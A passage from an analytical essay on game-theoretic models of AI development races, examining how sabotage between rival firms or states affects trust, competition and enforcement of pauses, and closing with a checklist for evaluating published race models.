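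Sabotage could also solve the trust problem in *Racing to Ruin*. With the higher hazard and a two-period delay, racing forever is worth 1.2 times a firm's current profits per period, and stopping first is worth 3.2 times that amount if the rival follows. If a firm that stopped could force its rival to stop after the same average delay, at no cost, it would get the 3.2 whether or not the rival was rational, so it would stop first even if it didn't trust the rival.

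But firms could also use sabotage to compete. In the first example, progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.8 but exposes those profits to the hazard. Setting back a rival at the same technology level raises profits at a rate of 0.5 without making the leading technology more dangerous. If sabotage cost nothing, it would become the better way to raise profits once the hazard passed 0.3, at a technology level of 1.0. The incentive would remain after both firms stopped building, because they would still be dividing the market. An agreement to stop building could therefore lead firms to compete through sabotage instead, unless it covered sabotage too.

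In a model of pacing, sabotage would mainly change the punishment for cheating. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites proposals to sustain cooperation between the United States and China by threatening data centres, but the firms in its model can respond to a cheat only by racing. Racing endangers the firm that does it and leaves the cheat with its lead. Suppose the other firm could erase that lead when it responded, again at no cost. At a hazard of 2.1%, cheating by racing permanently would then be unprofitable for response lags of up to about 12 years, rather than six months.

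These are upper limits on how much sabotage could help. Real attacks use up resources, sometimes fail and may hit a firm that never cheated. They could also disrupt the signals that restraint relies on, since a project stopped by an attack may look like one that chose to stop, and it may start again.

### A checklist for published models

1. Find out what the loser gets. If the answer is nothing, try giving it half the winner's prize. A conclusion that disappears applies only to a winner-takes-all race.

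2. Check whether the players agree about the prize and the danger. RAND lists differing perceptions among the limits of its own model, and also countries that gain or suffer unequally.

3. See whether a player's choices can change the chance of disaster. If they can't, the model will show danger having little effect on behaviour because its author assumed as much.

4. Compare the payoff from disaster with the payoff from losing. If the two are equal, a player with little hope of winning has almost no interest in anyone's safety.

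5. Ask whether the rival chooses whether to race, as in RAND's model, or whether the author takes its deployment for granted, as Tan does.

6. Count the equilibria. If racing and restraint are both possible, the payoffs alone don't predict a race, and the author needs to explain why players would expect one outcome rather than the other.

7. Look for the delay between an action and the response to it. A model with instant observation will usually be too optimistic about agreements. Faster news isn't always better, though, so try several speeds.

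8. Check whether the danger ends when development does. The effect of a pause may depend on this more than on how large the danger is.

9. List what the players can do to each other. A model without sabotage can still explain racing, but its advice about pauses may fail once rivals can attack. In a model with sabotage, check that it can raise the risk of disaster as well as lower it.

10. Add a third player. Many results for two sides change when someone else can benefit from an attack, suffer from it or take over the victim's staff and chips.

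11. Convert the parameters into years and percentages. If a result needs a 63% chance of disaster within a year, see what happens at 5%.
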